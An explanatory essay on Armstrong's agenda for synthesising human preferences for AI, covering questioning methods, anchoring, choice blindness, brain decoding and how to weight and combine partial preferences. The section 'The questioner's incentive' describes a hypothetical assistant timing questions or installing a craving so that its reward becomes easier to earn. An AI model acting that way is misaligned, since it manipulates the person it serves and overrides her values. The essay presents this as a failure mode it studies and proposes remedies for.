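Another reader argued that a machine trained to predict people should arrive at the idea of preferences by itself, because the idea makes prediction easier. When two hockey teams switch ends after the first period, an observer who knows what each team wants has only one thing to update, while an observer without the idea of wanting has to relearn every movement. Armstrong doubted that the best way to divide up a model for prediction would also be the best way to separate preferences from everything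 else, since people find that separation easy only because they already have a theory of mind. He thinks the question has to be settled by experiment. In his optimistic scenario, a few assumptions let an algorithm sort a brain into plausible parts. In his pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are so tangled that even many labelled examples are not enough to separate them.

### Preferences relative to a model

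Charlie Steiner, who is sympathetic to Armstrong's project, argues in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) that human values appear only within a narrow range of descriptions, more abstract than biology but less abstract than population statistics. A machine trained only to predict people will tend to move to a lower level, where there are cells and signals but no values. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for treating something as an agent with beliefs and aims. Steiner points out that this stance is a family of strategies for understanding people, and that an engineer needs much of it just to extract partial preferences, because she has to recover both the comparison a person made and the model they were using.

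A reader answered that different human brains must encode the world differently too, yet travellers who make an honest effort learn the values of foreigners reasonably well. The reader added that it would be even better if a machine could express a person's values in terms of cells. Steiner replied that the level of description matters in new cases. With today's technology, a person who wants to be healthy and a person who wants her present organs to stay as they are need much the same care, but the first might be happy to have artificial organs and the second would refuse them. The reader then proposed a procedure much like concept extrapolation, in which the machine asks people about cases where reasonable generalisations conflict, but Steiner didn't trust people to answer well about situations far from their experience.

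In a comment on Armstrong's agenda, Steiner went further and argued that a human being is a cluster of atoms, which has preferences only once somebody describes it in less detail. The preferences belong to that description, so after an engineer has chosen a model of Dana and a procedure for learning her values, there are no separate "actual preferences" to check the answer against. Another reader made the similar argument that dividing Dana's mind into Freud's libido, ego and superego, instead of internal models, would give the engineer different values from the same brain.

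Armstrong largely agrees, and replied that this is one reason he writes of synthesising a person's utility function rather than learning it. He would tell the public that people have no fully consistent preferences, and that the machine looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions.

Something can depend on a description without being arbitrary. No single molecule has a temperature, but a thermometer reading of a bath can still be wrong. The comparison is limited, because physicists who describe the bath differently will agree about when it is cool enough to get into, while engineers with different models of Dana may order her different dinners. The engineers need another reason to choose between the models. Steiner suggests modelling people as they themselves want to be modelled. An engineer could show Dana one account in which she gives in to temptation and another in which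 she simply likes takeaway, and ask which she recognises. Her answer would carry some authority, but how she wants others to see her is one more preference, and the engineer can't interpret it without already having some model of her.

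## Measuring internal models with questions and brain recordings

Under Armstrong's definition, Dana's preferences are comparisons she makes in her internal models, but she makes very few at any moment. While she answers an email, she isn't thinking about dinner, but she would think of several options if someone mentioned food. The engineer therefore needs evidence about the comparisons Dana would make as well as those she is making now. The engineer can ask Dana questions or record her brain activity.

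### Short questions

Armstrong's essay *One-step hypothetical preferences* proposes using every small event that could make Dana judge something, such as a question from a friend, an email, or a kitchen shown on a television in the background. If h is one such event, f(h) is the partial preference it would prompt. Her preferences are then the values of f(h) for all the events that could happen to her in, say, a week. She only has to think the judgment, not say it aloud. Nobody could try out so many events on one person, so the machine has to estimate f from whatever evidence it can get.

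Each event must be short, and it must be the first of its kind that week. If someone lectures Dana for an hour on factory farming and then asks about dinner, the lecture will heavily influence her answer. A first question would also influence her answer to a second, though less strongly, because it has already made her think. The subject can still be new to her. One example in the essay is whether a tribe of Neanderthals discovered today should have human rights. Few people have considered this, so their answers extend their values one step beyond everyday life, hence the name "one-step hypotheticals".

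Armstrong gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world where plants are conscious, because people have no experience of them and their concepts may no longer fit. Even if Dana is completely certain that she would never cook a conscious carrot, the procedure should give her answer little weight, because the weight reflects the engineer's doubt about what the answer means. Armstrong also treats some predictions as wrong. For example, people often imagine that reaching a goal will satisfy them for years, then get used to it within months.

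Even ordinary questions get inconsistent answers. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone what she would pay for a small violin, at different times and in different words. Her answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change if the seller accurately calls the violin handmade. The engineer could take the average, give the evening answers more weight because there are fewer of them, or decide that the person's mood at one of these times represents her best. In practice, the engineer would get only one or two answers before the questions changed the person's attitude to the violin. Armstrong suggests learning the patterns from many objects, so that if someone usually names different prices in the morning, the engineer can correct a single morning answer.

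Armstrong's method relies on the normative assumption that a person's first, lightly prompted judgement is closer to her preference than one she reaches after a long discussion. A reader asked why the later answers should be considered less reliable, since people usually trust an opinion more after they have thought about it for longer. Favouring early answers is safer because a long discussion gives the questioner more power over the result, but someone who trusted the questioner could reasonably choose differently.

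The method also misses preferences that take a long time to form, such as a view Dana would hold only after weeks of reading, or a taste for bitter vegetables she would acquire only by eating them for a month. It handles conditional preferences awkwardly. Dana may want to become a vegetarian if she hears a convincing argument for it, and Armstrong would count this wish only if a short stream of information could meet the condition. Without that limit, a general wish to believe whatever long theory sounds convincing would again let a machine change her preferences by persuasion.

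### When asking creates the answer

Another reader asked whether these questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make something up. Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He expects people to contradict themselves more on unfamiliar questions than on ordinary ones, but he doesn't expect their answers to be random.

The best-known evidence that people make up their answers is in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, by the economists Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy it. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the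 fifth with the lowest offered $16.

A student may not know what a keyboard is worth, so the researchers next used an unpleasant sound, which 132 people heard before they priced it. Some were first asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others were asked the same about 50 cents. The first group then demanded an average of 40 cents to hear the sound, and the second group 60. The gap didn't close over nine rounds of pricing, and an auction didn't close it either. In the auction, 53 students bid against one another in small groups, after a starting question about either 10 cents or a dollar. Bids within each group became more alike, but the 10-cent groups earned an average of 8 cents per sound and the dollar groups 59.

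Yet people's prices were consistent with one another. They asked for more money to hear a longer sound, and over 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball. Ariely and colleagues explain this with an example about wine. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average bottle. If she is asked whether she would pay $25 and happens to say yes, she will then price a rare bottle above $25 to be consistent. Her prices then look as if they came from stable values, even though the first was nearly arbitrary.

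This is a problem for an engineer who tests Dana's answers by checking that they agree with one another. Suppose the assistant asks early on whether she would pay $30 to avoid cooking, and she says yes. Her later answers about washing-up, delivery fees and evenings off may all be consistent with a high value for her time. If the assistant had started at $5, they would probably have been just as consistent with a low value.

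In a version of the experiment with social security numbers and longer sounds, students with high numbers demanded $5.76 on average and those with low numbers demanded $3.55. But when they ranked the sound against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their social security numbers made no significant difference. People may therefore know fairly well which of two things is worse without knowing how much money the difference is worth. An engineer should trust Dana's comparisons more than her prices. However, partial preferences need weights as well as directions, and weights are more like prices than comparisons.

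The size of the effect is in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Other replications have had mixed results. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 measured effects of all kinds, finds a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, but smaller or absent effects when the starting number is random or when people have money at stake. So the $56 and the $16 are not reliable figures. But Dana would probably take a number from a household assistant as a hint about the usual price, so the weak results for random numbers are less reassuring than they seem.

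The engineer may not be able to measure how easily numbers sway Dana and correct for it. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted that people could quantify this for a single person, and *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion from more than 50,000 estimates. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies showing that people sometimes have no prior sense of even whether an experience is good or bad, including after they have tried a sample.

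### Choices people did not make

Making a choice can also change a preference. In a classic experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Critics pointed out that this could happen without any change of preference. Suppose Dana gives soup and pie 6 out of 10 each, and her ratings are slightly noisy. If she then picks the soup, she probably liked it a little better all along, and her second ratings may reflect that. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the results of experiments designed to avoid this error and still found that choosing changes preferences.

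In a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and said which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On a few trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. People noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time. In many of the remaining cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected a moment earlier, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

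Swapping also avoids the statistical error in the older experiments, because people who didn't choose a face haven't revealed an existing liking for it. When people later saw the same pairs again, they tended to favour the face they wrongly believed they had chosen before. If an assistant delivered the wrong dinner and told Dana it was the one she had asked for, she might defend it and also order it next time.

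*Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (Remington, White and colleagues, 2024) notes a less alarming explanation, which is that some researchers think people in these experiments are responding to social pressure. They may notice the trick and be too polite to mention it, or care so little about two similar faces that they accept either. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they covertly detect swaps. If so, some people retain more information about their choice than they report.

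Under both explanations, an engineer can learn less from Dana's reasons, because she either doesn't know why she chose or knows and says something else. The experiment casts less doubt on the original choice, since nothing in it shows that people chose the first face at random. An engineer who uses Dana's explanations as evidence of partial preferences has to assume that they describe the comparison that led to her choice, rather than one she composed afterwards. The evidence is against making that assumption routinely, so it is safer to ask Dana for the comparison before she chooses than to ask for her reason afterwards.

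### The questioner's incentive

So far the questioner has influenced people by accident or for the sake of an experiment. A machine that acts on the answers may have a motive to do so. Suppose the assistant earns 10 points for a successful evening if it has learned that Dana wants takeaway, which is easy to arrange, but only 6 if it has learned that she wants to cook. The tempted Dana chooses takeaway 44 per cent of the time in the morning and 70 per cent in the evening. If the assistant asks in the morning, it expects

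0.44 × 10 + 0.56 × 6 = 7.76,

and in the evening it expects

0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 6 = 8.8.

It will ask in the evening because its own score is higher when Dana wants the easier thing, whether or not it treats evening answers as more accurate.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a more drastic form of this, in which a machine replaces a person's behaviour. They mention manipulative advertisements as a mild present-day case, since a system can show them to people and then infer from their purchases that they like the product. In the model, the machine chooses once, at the start, whether to leave the person alone or to pick any reward R′ and turn her into someone who pursues it perfectly. R is her original reward.

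Three decompositions fit all her behaviour in both cases. In the first, she is rational throughout and has always wanted R′ if an intervention occurs. In the second, the intervention disabled her planning but happened to push her towards what she wanted anyway. In the third, she still wants R, and the machine has forced her to act against it. Most people would choose the third for a woman whose assistant had operated on her brain, but her behaviour doesn't favour it over the other two. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine overrides a person's reward when it puts her in a situation where her own policy has high regret under R.

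A machine may do this even if it is nearly certain that she wants R. Let ε be the small probability it gives to the account in which R′ really counts. Leaving her alone is worth V*_R, the most she can get from R, if she is rational. Intervening is worth

ε V*_R′ + (1 − ε) V_R(π′),

where π′ is the policy that best pursues R′. Suppose Dana's dinners are worth 0.6 an evening to her, on a scale that goes up to 1. The assistant could give her a love of a chime that it can play whenever it likes, which would be worth a perfect 1 every evening. If it gives the chime a 1 per cent chance of counting, and listening to it lowers the value of her dinners to 0.598, then intervening is worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.598, or about 0.602. That is slightly more than 0.6, so the assistant installs the craving.

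This argument needs a reward that is very easy to satisfy and does little harm to the old one. If the person is irrational, the machine has a reason to take over even without such a reward, and even if it is certain what she wants. The tempted Dana loses about 2.6 points an evening through her own choices, and an assistant that could make her a perfectly rational cook would recover all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of an argument by other researchers that a robot shouldn't always obey an irrational person. They also admit that their definition of overriding has no natural zero, so failing to make Dana perfectly rational counts as overriding her too. The formalism shows why a machine might take over, but not what would be wrong with that, because it doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination.

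The simplest remedy is to limit the questioner's opportunities to manipulate the answers, as one-step hypotheticals do. Another is to change its incentives. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, works out when machines that learn their values have a reason to manipulate the learning, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has none. One way to make an agent indifferent is to give it extra reward when an answer would otherwise lower its total. If Dana's assistant receives 4 extra points whenever she says she would rather cook, it expects 10 points whatever she says and whenever it asks, so it has no reason to influence her answer. But it also has no reason to stop a restaurant from influencing her, or to prefer a good question to a bad one, so the engineer still has to choose the questions.

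In 2020, Armstrong and three colleagues gave a general condition, which they called unriggability. A learning process is unriggable if the reward that the machine expects to end up with is the same whatever it does:

E[ R | π₁ ] = E[ R | π₂ ] for any two of its policies π₁ and π₂.

The assistant that chose when to ask Dana fails this test. It can still fail if the engineer sets the time, because it could talk to her the night before. It passes if its target is what Dana would have said on a particular morning before anyone installed it. The assistant can't change that, so learning her preferences becomes like learning any other fact about the past. But it will keep following her preferences from that morning unless someone sets a new date, and that person then needs protection from the assistant's influence too.

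### Predicting choices from brain activity

Brain recordings might avoid some of these problems, since a person doesn't have to answer anything. Alec Smith, Douglas Bernheim, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel tested this in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014). They scanned blood flow in people's brains while showing them pictures of snacks, without asking them to choose. Separately, the same people made real choices between snacks. They fitted a statistical model relating these choices to the earlier brain responses, then used it to predict choices between snacks it hadn't been fitted to, and choices by new groups of people. The predictions were far from perfect, but accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible.

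This is close to a measurement of Armstrong's f. Each picture is a short event, and the scanner records the person's reaction without them having to put it into words. This method could be especially useful for things that people rarely choose, such as a new park. Economists usually have to ask people what they would pay for a park, which raises the problem with prices again.

However, the researchers used choices to train the model to interpret brain responses. Like Centaur, the network trained on psychology experiments, it can therefore learn to predict only what someone would choose. To treat that prediction as a preference, the engineer must assume that Dana's choices are right, which is the assumption the engineer used brain recordings to avoid.

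Later recordings carry much more detail. In 2025, Erin Kunz, Frank Willett and colleagues used electrodes implanted in the brains of four people with severe paralysis to decode sentences they only imagined saying. At best, the system got 74 per cent of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. They also showed that a system could stay off until the user imagined a password. The work was meant to restore speech, not to study preferences, and the method requires brain surgery. But it suggests that an engineer might one day read "I'd rather cook" before Dana decides whether to say it. That would help if she was being polite, but not if an earlier question had put the sentence into her head. The engineer would also still be assuming that people mean what they say to themselves.

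### Recovering a model of the task and looking for it in the brain

Zhengwei Wu, Xaq Pitkow and colleagues start from behaviour and use the recordings to look for the beliefs behind it. Their method, in *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), is called inverse rational control. It assumes that an animal acts rationally given its own understanding of its task, which may be wrong. A foraging animal might visit a box too often because it believes that food reappears there faster than it does. Let θ stand for everything the animal assumes about the task, together with how much it values food and minds effort. The method looks for

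θ̂ = the θ that makes the observed actions most probable, given what the animal saw.

Nobody can observe the animal's changing beliefs, so the researchers have to account for every belief it could have held when they calculate θ̂. Once they have θ̂, they can work out what the animal should have believed at each moment, for example that there was a 30 per cent chance of food in the left box. They then look in the neural recordings for a pattern that tracks this probability. They also check that the pattern changes as the belief should when new evidence arrives, and that it predicts the next action.

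Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated foragers controlled by artificial neural networks. It recovered the assumptions and rewards that the researchers had built in, and found the corresponding beliefs in the network's activity. This is a good test of the mathematics, but real animals are harder to study because they may not act rationally even given their own assumptions and rewards, and because an experimenter records only a small fraction of their neurons.

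The method could help the engineer tell the steady Dana from the mistaken one, which receipts can't do because both order equally often. In the mistaken account, Dana believes there is a 7.5 per cent chance that the grocer is open. If a pattern in her brain rises when she passes the lit window and falls again at home, the engineer has a reason to prefer that account. The tempted Dana is more difficult because the method assumes that people act rationally given their own beliefs and rewards. Unless the engineer first wrote temptation into the model, the method would have to explain her heartburn by a false belief or a strange reward.

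Finding Dana's beliefs would not settle what she wants either. Her mirror image believes the same things about the grocer at every moment, so the same neural patterns would fit both accounts, and only the assumption that Dana is rational rules out the mirror image.

### Wanting and liking

An engineer could instead look for a signal of value in the brain, rather than inferring value from choices or beliefs. Two candidates are wanting and liking, which Sotala's account had to choose between. In rats, changing dopamine levels can change wanting without changing liking. When Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without help. But when the researchers put sugar in the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as other rats do, which researchers treat as a sign of pleasure. Drugs that boost dopamine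 can also make rats work harder for sugar without increasing the licking.

Wanting something and enjoying it usually go together, so in ordinary life it hardly matters which of them an instrument measures. But in addiction, people can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

The signal an engineer measures depends largely on how she calibrates her instrument. If she fits brain activity to what Dana orders, she will tend to measure wanting, because wanting drives the orders. If she fits it to Dana's expression or ratings during the meal, she will measure something closer to liking. Both instruments could pass every accuracy test and still lead to different dinner recommendations.

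More precise recordings won't settle whether liking or wanting should count as a preference. If we count liking, we assume that people prefer what feels good. That works for food, but it leaves out a parent's preference to get up at three in the morning for a crying baby, which the parent doesn't enjoy at all. Counting wanting would include whatever moves a person to act, even the compulsions that made Sotala favour liking. Dana could say which one she wants the assistant to follow, but her answer would again depend on when it asked her.

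## Combining partial preferences into one reward

The engineer now has a long list of Dana's partial preferences, with a rough weight for each. The preferences come from different moods and internal models, and many conflict. The assistant can serve only one dinner tonight, so the engineer has to turn the list into a single reward function.

Armstrong's synthesis groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to every situation, puts the groups on a common scale, weights them and adds them up. Dana's meta-preferences then adjust the weights. Armstrong wants the result to be adequate rather than elegant, because he thinks pursuing elegance could mean losing things people care about.

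### Why one function at all

Armstrong accepts that human preferences are very far from a utility function, but he wants to end up with one, mainly because it will not drift. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he describes someone who swaps a chocolate mousse for a cherry pie, then the cherry pie for a maple pie. If she also prefers mousse to maple pie, she could keep swapping forever, paying a little each time. In practice she notices the cycle and stops, but where she stops depends on which dessert came first. Armstrong expects people to remove such inconsistencies as they gain more control over their own minds, much as some investment bankers have trained themselves to maximise expected money. He would rather choose the function deliberately than let the order of events determine it.

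The interviewer suggested that someone might want her preferences to depend on the order of events. Armstrong replied that a utility function can allow for this because it can score whole histories. It can even represent a strict moral code, by giving 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any of them. But this flexibility weakens the case for utility functions. If a utility function can represent any pattern of choice, then requiring one rules nothing out, and the stability comes from writing a rule down and keeping to it, which someone could also do with another kind of rule. Armstrong's answer is that the alternatives he has seen are ad hoc or incomplete.

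*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and disputes that people or machines ought to maximise expected utility. One reason is that some values may have no common scale. Suppose Dana can't say whether an evening of cooking or an evening with her sister would be better. If the two were exactly equal, adding a slightly nicer pudding to the first should make her prefer it. If she still can't say, the evenings are not equal, and no pair of numbers can describe her attitude. Synthesising a reward would mean making up an answer. This is a smaller problem for Armstrong, who says he is constructing Dana's utility function, than for someone who claims to discover it, but the assistant would still act on the made-up answer.

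### Grouping

Armstrong groups partial preferences whose concepts have similar webs of connotations. Without this grouping, the engineer's result would agree with everything Dana had ever thought but be useless in a new restaurant. In the interview, Armstrong starts with a preference for going to the cinema on a particular day with a particular friend. Grouped with other preferences about films and company, it supports a more general judgement of what the person likes to watch and with whom.

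Armstrong contrasts this with a spreadsheet that the writer Jacob Falkovich used to find a life partner. Falkovich first divided his goal into subgoals and then compared candidates on each. Armstrong instead wants machine learning to infer the subgoals from comparisons. A person's meta-preferences can help, because someone who wants to be free of bias has some idea of what counts as a bias, and the machine can use that idea to sort her other preferences.

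Suppose the grouping leaves Dana with just two concerns about tonight's dinner, taste and health. She can order a takeaway, cook, or finish a pot of soup left over from Sunday. Her answers give these scores:

| | Takeaway | Cooking | Leftover soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Health | 0 | 2 | 3 |

An engineer could try to skip the internal models and look for a few groups that explain Dana's choices. In 2002, Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler showed that n − 1 rankings can explain any choices among n options if a person may switch rankings between menus. To see why, take an option y that Dana does not choose from the full menu. For each of the other options, write a ranking that puts that option first and y second. When she chooses one of the other options, the ranking with that option first explains her choice. When she chooses y, the menu must lack at least one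 option, and the ranking with a missing option first explains her choice because y comes next.

Two rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among three dinners. If Dana never cooks when all three are available, then takeaway–cooking–soup and soup–cooking–takeaway will explain anything she does with a smaller menu. Those are her rankings by taste and by health, but because they would fit any choices she made, a perfect fit would be no evidence that she thinks about either. But Kalai and his colleagues also proved that, as the number of options grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than n − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. If two rankings explained all Dana's choices among thirty dinners, the engineer would have good reason to think they reflected something real.

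### Extending a preference to every situation

A partial preference covers only the situations the person had in mind. Armstrong wants to turn each group of partial preferences into a preference that compares all possible worlds, but only in the respect the group is about. For example, a fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere, but it would not cover music.

*Full toy model for preference learning* shows that partial preferences can be extended in many ways even in a very simple world. A robot sorts red cubes, called rubes, and blue eggs, called bleggs, into bins. When a purple cube arrives, the robot could get no reward for sorting it, a smaller reward for sorting it as a rube, or a reward for putting it in one of two spare bins between the rube bin and the blegg bin. All three options give the same rewards for red cubes and blue eggs. A purple icosahedron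 then arrives, with a colour exactly halfway between the two kinds and a shape a bit like both. This robot associates rubes with sharp edges, so it treats the icosahedron as more of a rube, but a robot with different associations might not.

Armstrong thinks that preferences being undefined in new cases is a harder problem than their being contradictory, changeable or easy to manipulate. One of his examples is an elected leader who starts to behave like a dictator. Someone who believes in both resisting tyrants and respecting elections may have no preference about such a leader until she encounters one. A more extreme example is a race of people bred to want to be slaves, though they don't enjoy it. Most objections to slavery assume that slaves are unwilling, and most people's idea of what is good for someone assumes that wanting and enjoying roughly go together.

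One reader objected to Armstrong's suggestion that standard machine learning could already make these extensions. The reader valued the existence of good conscious experiences, but had no way of telling whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having them. People try to answer such questions by doing philosophy, so the reader proposed working out what that involves and teaching it to a machine.

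Armstrong agreed that machine learning cannot do this yet, but he replied that the problem belongs to symbol grounding, especially the web of connotations, rather than to the step that extends preferences. This makes the procedure tidier but leaves the problem just as large. For example, the usual signs of consciousness include speech, flinching from injury and having a brain, and the hard cases have some of these signs but lack others. Armstrong was also unsure whether preferences have to cover every situation before anyone combines them, which seems a more useful point. Dana's assistant needs her views only on the dinners it could serve.

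Extending preferences in this way depends on concept extrapolation, which Armstrong later studied in its own right. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) includes the examples of what happens to the concept of mass when special relativity turns out to be true, and whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

### Turning comparisons into scores

The comparisons within a group may be inconsistent. *Toy model piece 2* considers partly contradictory intuitions about worlds with different numbers of smiles, some about small changes and others about large ones. The sorting robot's preferences about rubes are also inconsistent. Its preference for a rube in the rube bin over one in the blegg bin has a weight of 20. But its preferences for the rube bin over the floor and for the floor over the blegg bin each have a weight of 12, which would make the total gap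 24.

No set of scores fits all three comparisons, so Armstrong looks for the best compromise. Let the floor score 0, the rube bin x and the blegg bin −x. His result for rubes is the x that minimises

20(2x − 20)² + 12(x − 12)² + 12(x − 12)².

Each bracket measures how far the scores miss one comparison, and the weight in front makes misses on strong preferences count for more. The minimum is at x = 10.46, so the gap between the bins is 20.9. The robot's preferences about bleggs are weaker, with weights of 17, 9 and 9, and the same calculation gives 8.60.

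The method can also produce preferences that nobody put in. The robot mildly dislikes seeing any object move to the right on a conveyor belt, but it has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg on the floor. Because no preference links these two sets of situations, Armstrong's default rule gives each set an average score of 0. A blegg at the start of the belt then scores +2, as though the robot liked having it there. Armstrong points this out and says that working through the example made him suspect there is a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

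He invented the robot for the example, and he assumes that machine learning will identify which differences between the robot's answers are noise. So the example is a useful check that the steps fit together, but it doesn't show that they would work on a person.

### Why rankings are not enough

It would be convenient if the engineer could combine Dana's concerns without any numbers. She could treat each concern like a voter and let the majority decide. Suppose there are three:

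| Concern | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | takeaway | cooking | soup |
| Pride in her own food | cooking | soup | takeaway |
| Saving effort | soup | takeaway | cooking |

Takeaway beats cooking on taste and effort, cooking beats soup on taste and pride, and soup beats takeaway on pride and effort, so preferring whichever option wins on most criteria leads to circular preferences. This can happen to real people. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of them made circular choices.

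Kenneth Arrow had proved that no voting rule avoids the problem altogether. Suppose a rule has to turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. Suppose also that it must rank A above B whenever every voter does, and that its ranking of A and B must depend only on how the voters rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions make one voter a dictator. For Dana, that would mean that a single concern, such as taste, settled every choice in which one option was better on that concern.

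A ranking also leaves out how much each concern matters in a particular case. Ranking tonight's dinners by taste gives the opposite order to ranking them by health, and both rankings would be the same whether the takeaway was slightly salty or poisonous. Armstrong's partial preferences have weights, unlike the votes in Arrow's theorem.

But weights alone are not enough, because the engineer also needs to know how many points of taste one point of health is worth. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when voters report how strongly they prefer each option, if those strengths can't be compared between voters.

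### Choosing a scale

Call this number k. Each dinner's total is its taste score plus k times its health score:

takeaway = 10,  cooking = 4 + 2k,  soup = 3k.

Takeaway has the highest total when k is below 3, cooking when k is between 3 and 4, and soup when k is above 4.

The simplest method is to add the raw scores, which sets k at 1 and gives totals of 10, 6 and 3. But Dana's taste scores may go up to 10 and her health scores only to 3 because the engineer's questions offered more answers about taste. Rescaling one group's scores doesn't change what that group prefers, so the engineer needs a way to normalise the scores, or put them on a comparable scale.

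Range normalisation rescales each group so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. Variance normalisation divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. In the interview, Armstrong says that he uses mean-max normalisation, which gives the best option a 1 and the average option a 0. Taking the average over tonight's three dinners, the methods give:

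| Method | k | Dinner with the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Raw addition | 1 | takeaway |
| Variance | 3.30 | cooking |
| Range | 3.33 | cooking |
| Mean-max | 4 | cooking and soup tie |

With range normalisation, the totals are 1 for takeaway, 1.07 for cooking and 1 for soup. Dana's answers were the same in every row, and only the engineer's choice of scale changed.

With all the normalised methods, the choice depends on what other options are available. Suppose the fridge also contains a diet shake that is as healthy as the soup but tastes so bad that Dana scores it −10. The range of the taste scores doubles, so k doubles to 6.67 and the assistant serves soup instead of cooking. Variance and mean-max normalisation also switch to soup, even though nobody was going to drink the shake. Arrow's condition about option C forbids this kind of influence, and his theorem doesn't apply to these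 methods because they violate that condition.

Another weakness of mean-max normalisation is that duplicate options can change the decision. If the delivery app lists the same takeaway twice, the average taste score goes up, k falls to 2.29, and the assistant orders the takeaway. Duplicates never affect range normalisation, since the best and worst scores stay the same. They do affect variance normalisation, but not enough to change tonight's dinner.

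The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have argued for variance normalisation, on the grounds that it gives each set of values equal influence. Range normalisation uses only the two extremes, so one very bad option can push the scores of the ordinary ones close together. With thirty dinners on the menu, one diet shake would affect the variance much less. The engineer could also calculate k once, from a fixed list of ordinary dinners, and keep it whatever is in the fridge. This would stop the shake from changing tonight's dinner, although she would still have to choose the list.

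Armstrong has not found a method with all the formal properties one would want, but he considers several methods acceptable. He also hopes that small changes in the weights won't matter much. For example, a powerful machine might mix two moral theories, one concerned with total happiness and the other with average happiness. It might create very different worlds depending on whether the mixture was 50–50 or 45–55, but he thinks most people would judge the worlds about equally good. Dana's example supports this hope when the methods nearly agree. At k = 3.33, picking the wrong dinner loses only 0.07 out of 1.07. But if k is really 1, serving her soup instead of the takeaway loses 7 points out of 10. His hope is therefore reasonable once the engineer has a fairly good idea of k, but it does not help her find k.

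### What justifies adding

In 1955, John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a weighted sum. He was writing about a society, but the mathematics also applies to concerns within one person. Suppose that Dana's preferences between gambles are consistent, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, both overall and when she considers any one concern alone. Suppose also that she is indifferent overall between any two gambles that are equally good on every concern. Harsanyi proved that her overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the utilities for the separate concerns, plus a constant. If she also prefers any gamble that is better on one concern and no worse on the others, the weights can all be positive.

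This works only if the scores describe attitudes to gambles. On taste alone, Dana would need to be indifferent between cooking, which scores 4, and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of takeaway and a 60 per cent chance of soup. If by 4 she meant only that cooking tastes quite nice, the theorem doesn't apply to her numbers.

Suppose the scores are the right kind of numbers. The gamble has an average health score of 1.8, while cooking has 2. Cooking is therefore as good as the gamble on taste and better on health, so any positive weights will rank it higher. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix k, and each of the three dinners is best for some positive value of k.

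The example also shows that a weighted sum chooses a compromise only when the compromise is better than gambling on the extremes. If cooking scored 1.7 on health instead of 2, it would be worse than the gamble, and no value of k would make it the best dinner. The assistant would serve takeaway below k = 3.33 and soup above it. This qualifies Armstrong's claim that a weighted sum will naturally produce compromises between conflicting preferences, and that one is almost always available. For instance, an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play violent online games.

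Dana is a single person, unlike a society, so the engineer can ask her what k should be. Armstrong says that a person's own mental exchange rate should ultimately decide how her preferences combine. The engineer could ask how much taste Dana would give up for a dinner that is one point healthier. But the anchoring experiments suggest that people answer questions about amounts less reliably than they make simple comparisons. A reader of the toy model said that people can also struggle to use a scale consistently when some things matter many times more than others, and may not realize it. The reader wanted a model of the person that could learn about such errors from other evidence. Dana's k may also be lower in the evening than in the morning, in which case the engineer has to choose between the two values.

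### Preferences about the sort of person to be

Armstrong doesn't think every preference should go into a simple sum. He wants to reduce poverty and the risk of human extinction, and if adding these preferences up meant he worked on only one of them, he wouldn't mind, because he would be doing the most good he could. He also wants to be generous and to read interesting books, but he would object if adding those preferences up meant he never read again. He calls the first kind world preferences and the second kind, which concern the sort of person he wants to be, identity preferences.

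Suppose Dana wants to be someone who cooks and someone who is close to her sister. She has ten free evenings and can spend each one either cooking or with her sister. An evening of cooking adds 1 to her cooking score, C, and an evening with her sister adds 1.1 to her family score, F. To maximise C + F, she should spend all ten evenings with her sister and never cook.

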